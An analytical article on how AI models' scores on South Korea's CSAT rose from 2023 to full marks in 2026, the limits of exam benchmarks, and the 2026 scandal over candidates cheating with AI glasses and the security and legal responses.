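Using free versions probably made a modest difference in math. ChatGPT's three scores are consistent with five mistakes in the 46 questions: one in the common section, one in calculus and three in geometry. SBS reports that ChatGPT missed questions 21 and 22, but two four-point mistakes in the common section would have ruled out a score of 96. Pyeon and colleagues, who paid for access to GPT-5, gave it the same questions as typed text and counted two mistakes, or none at high effort. By that comparison, the free version made three to five more mistakes.

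The Korean scores need another explanation. GPT-5 scored 95 on the 2025 paper in August but 53 on the 2026 paper in November, with the same elective. Its training data ended before the 2025 exam, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers, though the chatbot may have searched the web. The 2026 paper may have been harder, but the scores of MarkerAI's models changed by only about ten points from one year's paper to the next, compared with GPT-5's 42-point drop.

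ChatGPT probably had trouble reading the Korean paper, or answered with very little reasoning. It got none of the 11 questions on language and media right, while someone guessing at random would get at least one right about 91 percent of the time. A comparison of the Yonsei group's own results also suggests this. The group reports 42.8 percent in Korean for GPT-5, below the 48 percent it had found for GPT-4 two years earlier, and it's hard to believe that OpenAI's models had become worse at Korean.

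Kim Jin-hyuk, a member of the group, suspected that DeepSeek had been unable to read some easy math questions with tables, and said the models' real ability was probably higher than their scores. The group left the questions as they were because it considered reading them part of the skill. That is reasonable for testing whether a chatbot could sit the exam, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how well the models understand Korean.

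Only 20 of the 50 questions in Sogang's test came from the CSAT, and the group picked hard ones. The other 30 were essay-style problems from entrance exams at ten Korean universities, Indian universities and the University of Tokyo's graduate engineering school. If each question was worth two points, as the published scores suggest, a model that solved every CSAT question but none of the others would score 40 out of 100. The article gives no separate score for the CSAT questions, so we can't infer much from a Korean model's 20-odd points about how it would do on an ordinary CSAT paper.

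This also explains why the foreign models fell short of full marks. Among them, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 88 and 99 percent on the CSAT questions in KCSAT-ML.

Foreign and Korean models answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain the large gap between them. In a second test, on ten problems at university level or above, foreign models scored between 82.8 and 90 and Korean ones between 7.1 and 53.3. When the researchers allowed three attempts per problem, Solar Pro-2 reached 70. If the 53.3 was also Solar's, and it had the same chance of solving every problem, three attempts should have raised its score to about 90. It fell short apparently because it kept failing the same few problems.

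But the models differed in more than their country of origin. Varco has only eight billion parameters and SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 has 72 billion, while the foreign models were among the strongest in the world. The Sogang group used the publicly released versions of the Korean models and planned to repeat the test when newer versions appeared.

### From near-perfect to perfect in 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The Korea Times reports that the model got full marks on the 2026 exam that month, with Chemistry I and Life Science I as its two inquiry subjects. A full set of subjects is worth 450 points, with 100 each for Korean, math and English and 50 each for Korean history and the two inquiry subjects.

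Gemini's result depended on the choice of subjects. It scored 445 out of 450 in a broader version of the test that added Physics I and Society and Culture. The four inquiry subjects are worth 200 points in total, so the testers must have halved those scores to keep the maximum at 450. If Gemini lost all five points in the inquiry subjects, it missed four or five of their 80 questions.

GPT-5.4 followed in March. Tyler Ryu, an OpenAI engineer, ran it on the 2026 exam and got 419.6 with a typical humanities combination and 415.9 with a science one, both about ten points higher than GPT-5.2's scores, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). The article gives no maximum for these scores, which may be sums of standard scores, so they can't be compared with totals out of 450. GPT-5.4 scored 448 in the same test in which Gemini scored 445. Gu Yu-gyeom, a computer science student who runs a separately reported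 CSAT benchmark, thought a perfect score was still some way off when the project began, but a model achieved one about three months later.

Kim Si-ho's group tested GPT-5.5 in June and published the result, 446.5 out of 450, in the *Journal of Platform Technology* in August. The model got full or nearly full marks in math, physics and Korean, all weak subjects for earlier versions. Kim told 오마이뉴스 that it had missed about three questions. Three wrong answers would normally lose at least six points, but two two-point questions and one three-point question would lose exactly 3.5 if all three were in the inquiry subjects, which are half-weighted.

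In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 450 without internet access on the broader test, which included all four inquiry subjects. GPT-5.6 came second with 448.5, GPT-5.4 third, and Claude Fable 5.1 fourth with 447.5. The results are posted on GitHub, along with the number of tokens each model used.

| Model | Score (of 450) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 450 | 357,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | 448.5 | 429,000 |
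| Claude Fable 5.1 | 447.5 | 562,000 |

Astra averaged roughly 1,500 tokens per question. The Korea Times attributes this low token use to a design that compresses and reuses earlier reasoning, but that explanation seems doubtful for an exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature in the company's programming tool, Codex, that lets the model keep notes when a long session fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Such notes help with a large programming job, where earlier findings can matter hours later, but the solution to math question 12 doesn't help with question 13. Reuse could save some tokens in the Korean section, where several questions share a passage, but Astra may just have needed less reasoning for each question.

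The exam was already public, so The Korea Times cautions that it may have been in Astra's training data, but adds that the same is true of rivals such as Claude Fable 5.1. That makes the ranking somewhat fairer, but the scores still don't show how any of these models would do on a new exam. Every 2026 result described so far has this problem, including Gemini's in February, three months after the exam.

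It is hard to tell from scores alone whether an AI system reasoned or relied on memory. On 17 November 2026, the newspaper Herald Business gave an AI system four questions about a literary work from the 2026 Korean section, with the answer options but without the text of the work. The system answered all four correctly (장, 2026, *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*), which has a 1 in 625 chance of happening by guessing. The article attributes this to inference from the options, and a good test-taker can sometimes spot the option that contradicts the others. But the system could also have remembered the exam or known the literary work.

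Exposure is a less convincing explanation in math. 장 (2026) reports in *‘국어 지문도 안 봤는데 다 맞혔다’…수능 문제 쉽게 푸는 AI* that three AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad's problems are new every year and much harder than the CSAT's. Claude's result on the 2027 exam also makes exposure less of a concern for math and English reading than for Korean and science.

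The table puts the main results in the order in which the testers obtained or published them.

| Date | Exam | Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Not reported | Math 17 |
| Jan. 2024 | 2023 | GPT-4 | PDF, tables typed by hand | Korean 48%, math 48% |
| Nov. 2024 | 2025 | o1-preview | Text, figures described in words | Korean 97 |
| Early 2025 | 2024 | GPT-4o | Images of questions | 66.1% overall |
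| Aug. 2025 | 2025 | GPT-5 | Math as images | Korean 95, math 82, English 92 |
| Nov. 2025 | 2026 | GPT-5 (free) | Math in LaTeX, figures in PDF | Korean 37–53, math 84–96, English 86 |
| Dec. 2025 | 20 CSAT questions, 30 others | Five foreign models | Not reported | Math 76–92 |
| Feb. 2026 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | 450 with two inquiry subjects |
| June 2026 | 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 446.5 of 450 |
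| Sept. 2026 | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 450 of 450 with four inquiry subjects |

### What accounts for the rise?

Reasoning is the best-supported explanation for the improvement. MarkerAI gave o1-preview and GPT-4o the same exam papers as text, and o1-preview scored 22 points higher on the 2025 exam and 23 points higher on the 2024 exam. Better image reading can't explain that gap, because neither model had to read an image. In math, Pyeon and colleagues and the KCSAT-ML study found large gains when the same model reasoned for longer. Kim Si-ho also dates the big improvement to GPT-5, which combined reasoning with image input.

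Reasoning was not enough by itself, however. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored only 78 in MarkerAI's test, three points more than GPT-4o, a large model that didn't reason, and 19 points less than a large model that did. Reasoning still seems to have helped at both sizes, since GPT-4o mini, a small model that didn't reason, scored 59.

Better image reading matters most in subjects where the figures contain data the text leaves out. Yonsei's physics scores rose from little better than guessing in November 2025 to full or nearly full marks in June 2026. Part of that rise may come from using a better version of ChatGPT than the free one, or from exposure to the exam in the meantime. But the rise is far larger than the effect of using the free version in math, so I don't expect those two factors to explain all of it.

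Some errors that looked like weak Korean were also problems with reading images. Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a question about melting rock for one about rock salt because it confused 암석 (rock) with 암염 (rock salt), according to ZDNet Korea's *의사 시험 붙은 GPT, 수능 지구과학 앞에서 멘붕*. The words share their first syllable, so even a model that could handle both words could still mix them up on a crowded page.

SBS attributed the low Korean scores of 2025 mainly to language and culture, saying that foreign developers give Korean a low priority. This explanation fits the results after GPT-3.5 poorly, though it may hold for GPT-3.5 itself, which did worse than guessing on MarkerAI's Korean paper. An American model had scored 97 in Korean a year before the SBS report, and a Chinese model got the best Korean score in Yonsei's own test. Sogang's results also show that models developed in Korea don't necessarily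 score well on Korean math questions. Models' Korean surely improved between 2023 and 2026, but by late 2024 it was no longer keeping the best models from a top grade.

Tools seem to have contributed least. OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 as its first reasoning models that could combine web search, Python and reasoning about images within ChatGPT. By then, o1-preview had come within one question of full marks in Korean, where a calculator is of little use. Sogang let the Korean models run Python, but most scored in the 20s, because a model can't write a useful program for a problem it doesn't understand. A model that already solves nearly everything could still get the last question or two right by running a program to check a long count.

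## What can the exam still tell us about AI when several systems score full marks?

Claude Opus 5.5 was one of several AI systems that got full marks on 2027 CSAT papers. The KSAT AI Benchmark, a private project, tested the newest models in Korean, English and math. Five got everything right: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. HeadTopics' *2027학년도 수능 AI 부정행위 우려, 온디바이스 기술이 해결책이다* reports that they took 7 to 19 minutes on average. Alibaba's Qwen got full marks in math and English, and Kimi, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got full marks in English.

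All five of the top models came out before the exam. Google released the newest, Gemini 4 Neon, only the day before, according to Artificial Analysis. None of the models can therefore have trained on the questions, though HeadTopics doesn't mention whether they had web access.

Gu Yu-gyeom, the student whose benchmark ranked GPT-5.4 near the top in March, posted results for the new exam on 20 November. The best OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models scored 450 out of 450 on a science student's set of papers, as the news agency Newsis reported in *전파 탐지로 못 잡는 온디바이스 AI…수능 부정행위 새 변수* (2026). Gu's project, CSAT-benchmark, may be the KSAT AI Benchmark under another name, so these results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

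Gu's set of papers included Earth Science I, a subject in which Gemini 2.5 Pro lost many points on the 2025 exam because it misread questions and figures. If the 2027 models worked from the original graphs and maps, they have largely overcome that problem.

### Different scores for the same system

The broadcaster SBS ran its own test with its in-house technology lab. ChatGPT's latest model got full marks in Korean, math and English in under ten minutes, while Gemini Neon made two mistakes, both in English (정, *10분 만에 푼 국영수 '만점'…"지금의 수능, 더는 안돼"*). Neon had a perfect score in the KSAT AI Benchmark, however.

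Luck alone could explain that. A model with 98 percent accuracy per question would get all 45 English questions right in 40 percent of runs and miss exactly two in 17 percent. The testers may also have used different effort settings or supplied the listening section differently, such as by script instead of recording. Knowing which two questions Neon missed would help. If one of them depended on a chart, the input format would be the first explanation to check, since it changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's earth science score by 20 points.

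ChatGPT's results in Korean vary much more. On the afternoon of the exam, 김 (2026) reported in *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* that Claude had answered all 56 questions in the Korean booklet correctly in two minutes and that ChatGPT had scored 76. Luck can't plausibly explain the same model scoring 100 in one test and 76 in another. ChatGPT is a product that runs several models, and the two tests probably used different ones.

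| System | Papers | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | English reading, math | Full marks | Under 5 minutes (own estimate) |
| Claude, exam day | Korean | Full marks | 2 minutes |
| ChatGPT, exam day | Korean | 76 | Not reported |
| Five models, KSAT AI Benchmark | Korean, English, math | Full marks | 7–19 minutes on average |
| ChatGPT's latest model, SBS | Korean, English, math | Full marks | Under 10 minutes |
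| Gemini Neon, SBS | Korean, English, math | Two errors in English | Not reported |

These times make Claude's estimate of less than five minutes for two subjects look more believable than older models' token counts did. If another leading model can finish three papers in under ten minutes, then five minutes for most of two papers is about right.

### The ceiling effect

A test can no longer distinguish between takers once they all score at or near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. This happens because a question gives the most information about a taker who has an even chance of getting it right. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of the result as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. It is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and about 0.01 when *p* is 99 percent, so the question gives roughly 1/25 as much information about the stronger taker.

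KICE includes a few questions in each paper that even excellent students may get wrong, and these still separate the top students. 세계일보 put the estimated Level 1 cutoff in Korean at 90 to 95 points, depending on the elective and the estimate, so a student could lose five points or more and still be among the top few percent. The leading AI models apparently have no such uncertainty on any question.

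Using only the hardest questions doesn't help much either. For its 2025 test, the Sogang University group chose the five hardest math questions from the common section and five from each elective, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Models Asked to Solve CSAT Math Problems*. That helped separate the models of the time, but it can't separate models that answer every question on the exam correctly.

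More questions of the same difficulty would help distinguish the systems, but slowly. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that is right 99 percent of the time, which matters to anyone who relies on it, yet both will often score 74 out of 74. Over four such tests, or 296 questions, the weaker model would have a 5 percent chance of a perfect record and the stronger one a 74 percent chance. That requires four different exams, and KICE holds only one CSAT a year.

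The exam is still a good measure of weaker models. In Gu's results, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough for a phone, scored 247 out of 450, and the even smaller E2B scored 207. Both are far from the maximum, so if next year's small model scores 350 on a comparable exam, that will show that small models have improved.

### The same thing in Japan

AI systems reached full marks on Japan's Common Test for university admission one subject at a time. Candidates took the 2026 test on 17 and 18 January, and the newspaper Nikkei and the start-up LifePrompt gave three AI models 15 of its main subjects under the official time limits. According to 세계일보, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 97 percent correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got 91 percent. The tutoring company Kawaijuku expected candidates to average 60 percent.

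GPT-5.2 had full marks in nine subjects, including both math papers and chemistry, so those subjects could no longer show whether a later OpenAI model was better. Geography still could, since GPT-5.2 scored 91 percent there. Gemini scored 82 percent and Claude 72, and all three models had trouble telling apart the colours of Japan's 47 prefectures on a map and answering questions that combined maps and graphs. As in Korean earth science, part of the difficulty was reading the images.

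OpenAI's models had scored 66 percent on the Common Test in 2024 and 91 percent in 2025, then gained another 6 points the following year. The share of wrong answers measures this progress better than the point gain, which had to shrink because a score of 91 can't rise by another 25. That share fell from 34 to 9 percent in the first year and from 9 to 3 in the second, so the models eliminated about three quarters of their errors and then two thirds of the rest. 세계일보 attributes the improvement to more training data, but reasoning seems a better explanation for the 25-point gain, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models between the 2024 and 2025 tests.

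GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Gemini and Claude but took two to three times as long. Gemini and Claude finished some subjects in four minutes and needed at most 20 for math or Japanese. LifePrompt's chief executive, Satoshi Endo, concluded that OpenAI's models suit precise work such as finance and law, and Google's and Anthropic's suit quick jobs such as summaries. I would be wary of that advice, because the test contained no contracts or company accounts, and a model that does badly on prefecture maps may read a contract very well.

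### What still separates the systems

Speed is the easiest way to compare models with equal scores, but one of the least reliable. In the KSAT AI Benchmark, the slowest of the five models with full marks took almost three times as long as the fastest. But sending all the questions at once gives a shorter time than sending them in sequence, and a busy server slows any model down. HeadTopics also doesn't make clear whether the average times cover one paper or all three. Either way, all five models are much faster than a student, who has 250 minutes for the three papers.

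Token counts don't depend on how busy the servers are. On the 2026 exam, Claude Fable 5.1 used 57 percent more tokens than GPT-6 Astra for a score 2.5 points lower. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Hanyang University, told The Korea Times that Astra's main advance was its ability to carry on from what it had already worked out, more than any increase in intelligence. Even if that explanation is doubtful for an exam, Lee was right to look beyond the score. At Opus 5.5's price for output, Fable's additional 205,000 tokens would cost about $4. Nobody would care about $4 for one exam, but a company that runs thousands of similar jobs would. (Different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable.)

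Price can reverse a ranking. 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, or nearly $6. Kimi was slower and wrote longer answers, but it may be the better choice for a student who wants help with English passages and can wait.

Scores also depend on which version is tested. ChatGPT's latest model got full marks in SBS's test, while the free version that The Korea Times used answered 32 of 46 math questions correctly. People who use that free version are not using the model that got full marks.

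Consistency would be the most useful thing to measure, but none of the reports on the 2027 exam gives figures for repeated runs. A tester could run each model ten times and count only the questions it gets right every time. With 74 questions and independent errors, a model with a 99 percent chance of answering each question correctly would average about 67, and one with a 99.9 percent chance would average about 73. In a single run, their expected scores would differ by less than one question. However, if a model makes the same mistake every time, ten runs reveal no more than a single run does.

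### What full marks show about a model's abilities

For reading and school math, the perfect scores are good evidence of real skill. The questions were new, some math questions have answers that a model can't guess, and testers with different setups got similar results from the best models. In March, Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, similarly took GPT-5.4's near-full marks in Korean on the 2026 exam as a sign that the model had become much better at following the logic of long texts, ZDNet Korea reports.

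I'd be most careful with Korean. An AI system had answered four literature questions from the 2026 exam without seeing the text, so full marks there don't prove that a model followed every passage. The answer sheet also doesn't show how a model reached its choice. In the earth science study, GPT-4o correctly calculated that B's peak wavelength was half of C's, then failed to recognise that C's was twice B's (ZDNet Korea describes the case). The error came to light because it chose the wrong option. If a second mistake had led it back to the right option, it would have got the points.

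In the same post, Kim Kyung-hoon argued that exams were becoming less useful for judging AI because models close to full marks have little room to improve. Kim thought how much a model helps people in their jobs would matter more, and pointed to GDPval, a test of professional tasks on which GPT-5.4 did at least as well as industry experts 83 percent of the time. OpenAI created GDPval and sells its models to businesses, so it benefits if people judge AI by GDPval instead of exams. The argument is still sound, but GDPval will also leave little room for improvement if models reach 98 or 99 percent.

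When GPT-6 Astra scored 450 in September, industry experts told The Korea Times that AI should also have to prove itself on open-ended problems. One unnamed expert said it would mean more if AI could handle workplace challenges with no predetermined answer. An exam question has one correct answer and includes all the information needed to find it, whereas at work someone has to identify the problem, notice what information is missing and decide when the result is good enough.

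Yun Gun-su, who came first in the second CSAT ever held and is now a professor at the science university POSTECH, makes a similar point about students. In The Korea Times' *Top scorer in inaugural CSAT tackles education sector challenges posed by AI* (2026), Yun says the exam can measure learning ability but can't assess whether a student can identify important research problems.

The objection is stronger for AI than for students, because people's abilities tend to go together. A university can assume that an applicant who scores 100 in math can also read an unfamiliar chart, keep track of a task for a week and ask for help when stuck, though the exam tests none of this. A language model may have been trained on far more exam questions than any student has seen and far fewer tasks of other kinds, so each of these abilities has to be tested separately.

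South Korea's government had a related problem in its contest to select national AI models. The start-up Motif had the best result on the contest's standard benchmark, but the experts and users who judged the models preferred others. Motif's total was 65.8 points, behind SK Telecom with 70.6, Upstage with 69.9 and LG with 69.0, according to *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026). Human judges have their own biases, and Motif had raised concerns about the evaluation.

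### Harder tests in late 2026

The best models still often misread professional charts. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, tests this skill with Chartography, a benchmark that includes survival curves from medical studies, contour maps and the candlestick charts that traders use. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 71 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, even though Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes on the CSAT math paper, including the questions with graphs.

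Three models have results on both Chartography and the 2026 CSAT. The CSAT scores below are percentages of 450.

| Model | 2026 CSAT | Chartography |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.7 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.4 | 46.2 |

On the CSAT, less than one percentage point separates the three, and anyone who saw only that column would call them equals. On Chartography, Astra is about 25 points ahead. (Surge AI tested the Sol version of GPT-5.6, and the CSAT result doesn't specify a version.)

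Operating a computer is also still hard for AI models. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, where a model completes tasks in ordinary software, Astra succeeded 72.6 percent of the time and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 65.7 percent of the time and took about 75 minutes. A model that answers an exam question in a few seconds can make mistakes at many points in 40 minutes of clicking and typing, and it has no answer options to help it correct them.

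The best AI systems can now do mathematics far beyond anything on a school exam. In November 2026, the same month as the CSAT, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it after Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, so no model could have found the solution in a textbook. OhmyNews' *AI '수능 100점' 시대, KAIST 입시에 주목해야 하는 이유* cites reports of the proof as one reason an admissions exam with five options per question is getting harder to defend.

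The proof makes it very hard to argue that AI's success in CSAT math is just exam technique, but it measures something different from the exam. A system can fail many times before it finds a proof, as long as someone can check the attempt that works, while Claude had to get 46 math questions right in a single attempt. A student who wants reliable homework help needs that kind of accuracy more than the ability to settle a famous conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis was also a problem that a human had chosen, so the proof doesn't address Yun's point about finding important questions.

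Companies that test AI can make their tests harder when models catch up. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, in fourth place, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* that Artificial Analysis updated the index about a week later and Kimi lost fourth place. KICE can write new questions every year, which deals with memorized answers, but it can't raise the difficulty to keep up with AI. When the 2026 English paper turned out too hard for students, KICE's head had to resign.

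## What do these results change for the exam itself?

An AI model's full marks matter in the exam room only if a candidate can consult the model there. On 15 November 2026, four days before the CSAT, the top scorer in that year's national tax accountant exam admitted to consulting generative AI during an exam, using a miniature camera and a smartphone. Newspim, a Korean news agency, reports that the candidate confessed to cheating in both stages of that exam and in the first stage of the public accountant exam.

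An implausible score exposed the candidate. The four proctors had noticed nothing unusual, and the room had no security cameras. The candidate had answered 159 of 160 first-stage questions correctly, with full marks on a tax law paper where 16,856 people averaged 30 points. According to 세계일보, nobody else scored 90 or more on that paper, and people online became suspicious.

A Level 1 grade in CSAT math would not by itself raise suspicion of cheating. By the estimated cutoffs, a score of 90 is enough for Level 1 with any elective, and well over 10,000 students reach that level.

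### Security on exam day

KICE announced in June that it would ban AI glasses after two people allegedly used them in English proficiency tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI smart glasses banned in exam halls in South Korea*. After the tax exam confession, the government added measures on 17 November, two days before the CSAT. Proctors inspected everyone's glasses and put stickers over the buttons on candidates' clothes in case one hid a camera. HeadTopics reports that about 8,400 extra staff joined the usual 75,000, or six to seven more at each of the 1,312 test sites. The government also blocked public Wi-Fi near the sites and sent emergency alerts to expose phones that candidates had not handed in.

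Students and teachers complained that the late changes caused confusion. Education minister Choi Kyo-jin resigned on 22 November and accepted responsibility for the lack of preparation, according to EdexLive's *South Korea's AI cheating scandal* (2026).

The ministry's preliminary figures showed 111 violations involving electronic devices, including five in which candidates used one. 세계일보's *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건…대학 합격 예정자 답안도 전수 재검토* (2026) updates the count with data up to 25 November. It reports 112 cases involving smart devices and lists other electronic devices separately, so the original 111 apparently covered only smart devices.

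| Violation | 2026 exam | 2027 exam, to 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Other electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Writing after time was up | 102 | 127 |
| Breaking answer-sheet rules in the fourth period | 74 | 127 |
| Other, such as ignoring a proctor | 19 | 57 |
| Total | 279 | 474 |

Smart-device cases rose to 3.6 times the previous year's number, but cheating may have risen much less. The Straits Times reports that the emergency alerts alone uncovered 54 of the first 111 cases. Violations without any device also rose, from 195 to 311, and AI use doesn't explain why more students kept writing after time was up. Thousands of extra staff were watching, so both numbers would have gone up even if candidates had behaved as they did the year before.

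Police initially investigated four cases. On 23 November, the ministry filed criminal complaints against six candidates. Three had photographed questions with a phone in a toilet, one had used a phone in the exam room, one had photographed questions with a small camera, and one had brought in smart glasses. Early reports were that the candidate had used the glasses, but the ministry later listed only possession. As of 20 November, nobody had confirmed that any of the 111 candidates had used AI, according to 세계일보.

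The authorities caught six people out of 551,864 registered candidates, or about one in 92,000. This figure excludes anyone they missed, and the tax exam's proctors had also reported nothing unusual.

### What a reporter scored with AI glasses

On the afternoon of the exam, a 세계일보 reporter used commercially available AI glasses connected to ChatGPT to answer the published papers. The reporter scored 90 in math (calculus elective) in 15 minutes and 84 in Korean in 45 minutes, both well within the official time limits.

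The math score would have earned Level 1, since the estimated cutoff for calculus was 84 to 86. The Korean score was below the estimated Level 1 cutoff of 90 to 95. ChatGPT's latest model got full marks in both subjects in SBS's test, so poor pictures probably caused most of the errors made with the glasses. The reporter had trouble capturing the long Korean passages, and the AI misread text that was blurred or cut off. The form of the input also lowered many models' scores in 2025.

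The trial had no proctor, and the reporter judged that using unmodified glasses would be conspicuous enough to make one suspicious. The result of 90 in 15 minutes therefore shows how well the technology can answer the questions, but very little about how often someone could cheat undetected. Smaller or better hidden equipment would be harder for a proctor to notice, as the tax exam case already showed.

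The mistakes in math were unusual. The glasses missed question 21, which teachers called the hardest on the paper, and also calculus questions 24 and 27, which are worth only three points each. They got questions 22, 28 and 30 right. A strong student can slip on an easy question too, so this pattern would never prove cheating and could at most help investigators choose which exam booklets to read first. Students do their working in the booklets, so a correct answer to a hard question with no working next to it would be better evidence.

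### AI logs and models that run offline

After the exam, the government also plans to look for cheating. The science ministry has arranged for global AI companies to help check whether anyone submitted CSAT questions to their services during exam hours. Investigators would combine the results with phone and Wi-Fi records.

The time of each upload matters. KICE published the math paper the same afternoon, and the 세계일보 reporter had a printed copy by 2:20 p.m. From then on, reporters, teachers and students could upload the same questions innocently. An upload at 11 a.m., in the middle of the math section, would be far more suspicious.

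Even then, investigators would have to link the upload to a candidate, who might have used someone else's account. Companies keep records for different lengths of time, and foreign companies may need a legal basis to hand over personal data. President Lee Jae-myung has asked officials to pursue a law that would require AI companies to provide such data for national exams.

None of this works if the AI runs on a device in the candidate's pocket. The company has no log because the questions never reach its servers, and a radio detector can't find a device that doesn't transmit. Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told HeadTopics' source that finding the device itself is the only clear defence. Kim added that a small model specialised for one subject could help a cheater even if it solved only a few more questions.

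Who would benefit depends on how good the small model is. The phone-sized Gemma 4 E4B got just over half of the points on the 2027 exam. It fails most of the hardest questions, so it could help a weak student a lot but would help little with a student who already gets nearly everything right. If small models improve as quickly as large ones have, they will soon be good enough to affect the top grades too.

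Metal detectors don't depend on a radio signal, so they could still find some of these devices. The ministry wants them at test site entrances and estimates that metal and radio detectors would cost about 40 billion won more, or roughly 30 million won per site. 프레시안's *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배* reports that the ministry's acting head, Choi Eun-ok, told parliament on 27 November that technology for detecting smart glasses is close to market but radio detectors need more development.

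### Could candidates have used AI in earlier exams?

Four days before the exam, an anonymous post claimed that its author had used a hidden camera and AI in the November 2023 CSAT, reached an average percentile of 98.6 and entered medical school. 오마이뉴스 rated the claim mostly false. GPT-4, the best model then available to the public, got only about half the questions right in Korean and math.

The rating concerns what AI could have achieved by itself. A strong student could still have brought in a device and gained a few marks, in English for example. But the rating is a good reason to reject the story that AI got someone into medical school in 2023.

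The same reasoning makes the November 2025 exam more worrying. It was the first on which AI could have produced top grades in math, since GPT-5 Codex could by then get full marks from images of the questions. iNews24, a Korean news site, reports that the education ministry will follow up credible tips about past exams but has no plan to review every paper. Schools have to keep exam booklets for one year, but an opposition lawmaker told parliament that 73 schools had destroyed the 2025 booklets early, so evidence from that exam is already disappearing.

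### A ten-year ban

On 29 October, the education ministry planned to extend the ban on cheaters retaking the CSAT from one year to three, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to pursue criminal punishment, 3-year exam ban for CSAT cheaters* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the ministry wanted a ten-year ban. On 2 December, the National Assembly's education committee passed a bill that included the ten-year ban, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-year ban for cheating* (2026). The legislation and judiciary committee still had to review the bill before a final vote, and the ruling party wanted to pass it in December.

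The bill distinguishes three levels of violation, according to SBS's *수능 부정행위시 응시제한 '1년→10년' 법안…교육위 소위 통과*. Candidates would lose their results and be banned from the exam for ten years if they photograph or transmit questions, get answers from AI, send someone else to take the exam, or use leaked questions. The ban for possessing a communication device would stay at one year. Minor violations, such as ignoring an instruction, would cost candidates only that year's results.

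A candidate caught in serious cheating in November 2026 could not take the exam again until November 2037. For most people, that effectively means losing the CSAT route to university.

The bill would apply to anyone caught on or after 19 November 2026, even for cheating in an earlier exam. The judiciary committee will have to decide whether that is acceptable for people who cheated in 2025, when the ban was one year. 박 (2026) points out in *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능?* that proving intent is another difficulty. The separate penalty for possession makes this less urgent, because the authorities can void the results of someone with smart glasses without proving that the person used them. But whether that person is banned for one year or ten would then often depend on what investigators can recover from the device.

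A harsher penalty also doesn't make detection more likely. Candidates who are sure they won't be caught have little reason to care whether the ban is one year or ten, so the detectors and extra staff may matter more than the law.

### Suspicion of honest students

The scandal has already hurt honest students. This year's perfect scorers did not want to be named, so the education news outlet Veritas Alpha, which usually interviews such students and names their schools, withheld their identities. A year earlier, news of a perfect scorer came out on exam day.

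These students can't easily prove that they didn't cheat. The Korea Times reports that the youngest person to pass the 2026 tax accountant exam tried to answer accusations by posting pictures of underlined textbooks and handwritten notes. Such pictures show that someone studied, but a person who studied could still have cheated. Supervising the exam well enough that nobody has reason to suspect them of cheating would protect students better than any evidence they can produce afterwards.

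The tutoring company Jongno surveyed 1,028 students and parents online between 17 and 20 November, and 90.7 percent said that AI cheating had lowered their trust in CSAT results. In the headline of its editorial on the survey, *수험생·학부모 90% “수능 못 믿겠다”… 근본 개편 시급*, 세계일보 reported this as 90 percent who can't trust the exam, but someone can trust it less and still trust it more than the alternatives. Only 54.4 percent wanted to change how the CSAT assesses students, and the survey took place in the most heated week of the scandal. The 71.2 percent who doubted that tighter security could stop cheating completely are surely right.

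### Is a question bad for students if AI can answer it?

Some critics object to the exam questions themselves, so better security would not satisfy them. Park Do-soon, who designed the CSAT and was KICE's first head, asked in an SBS interview whether exams need to include questions that AI can answer. Park thinks schools demand too much memorization and should have students present and discuss more.

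Taken literally, a rule against questions that AI can answer would exclude almost every question, since AI systems now prove famous conjectures and write essays. Written answers may have other advantages, but they don't prevent candidates from using AI. The tax exam's second stage consisted of essay questions, and the candidate who confessed to cheating in it scored 663 out of 800. In October, a candidate at Yonsei University's written math exam was caught with AI glasses.

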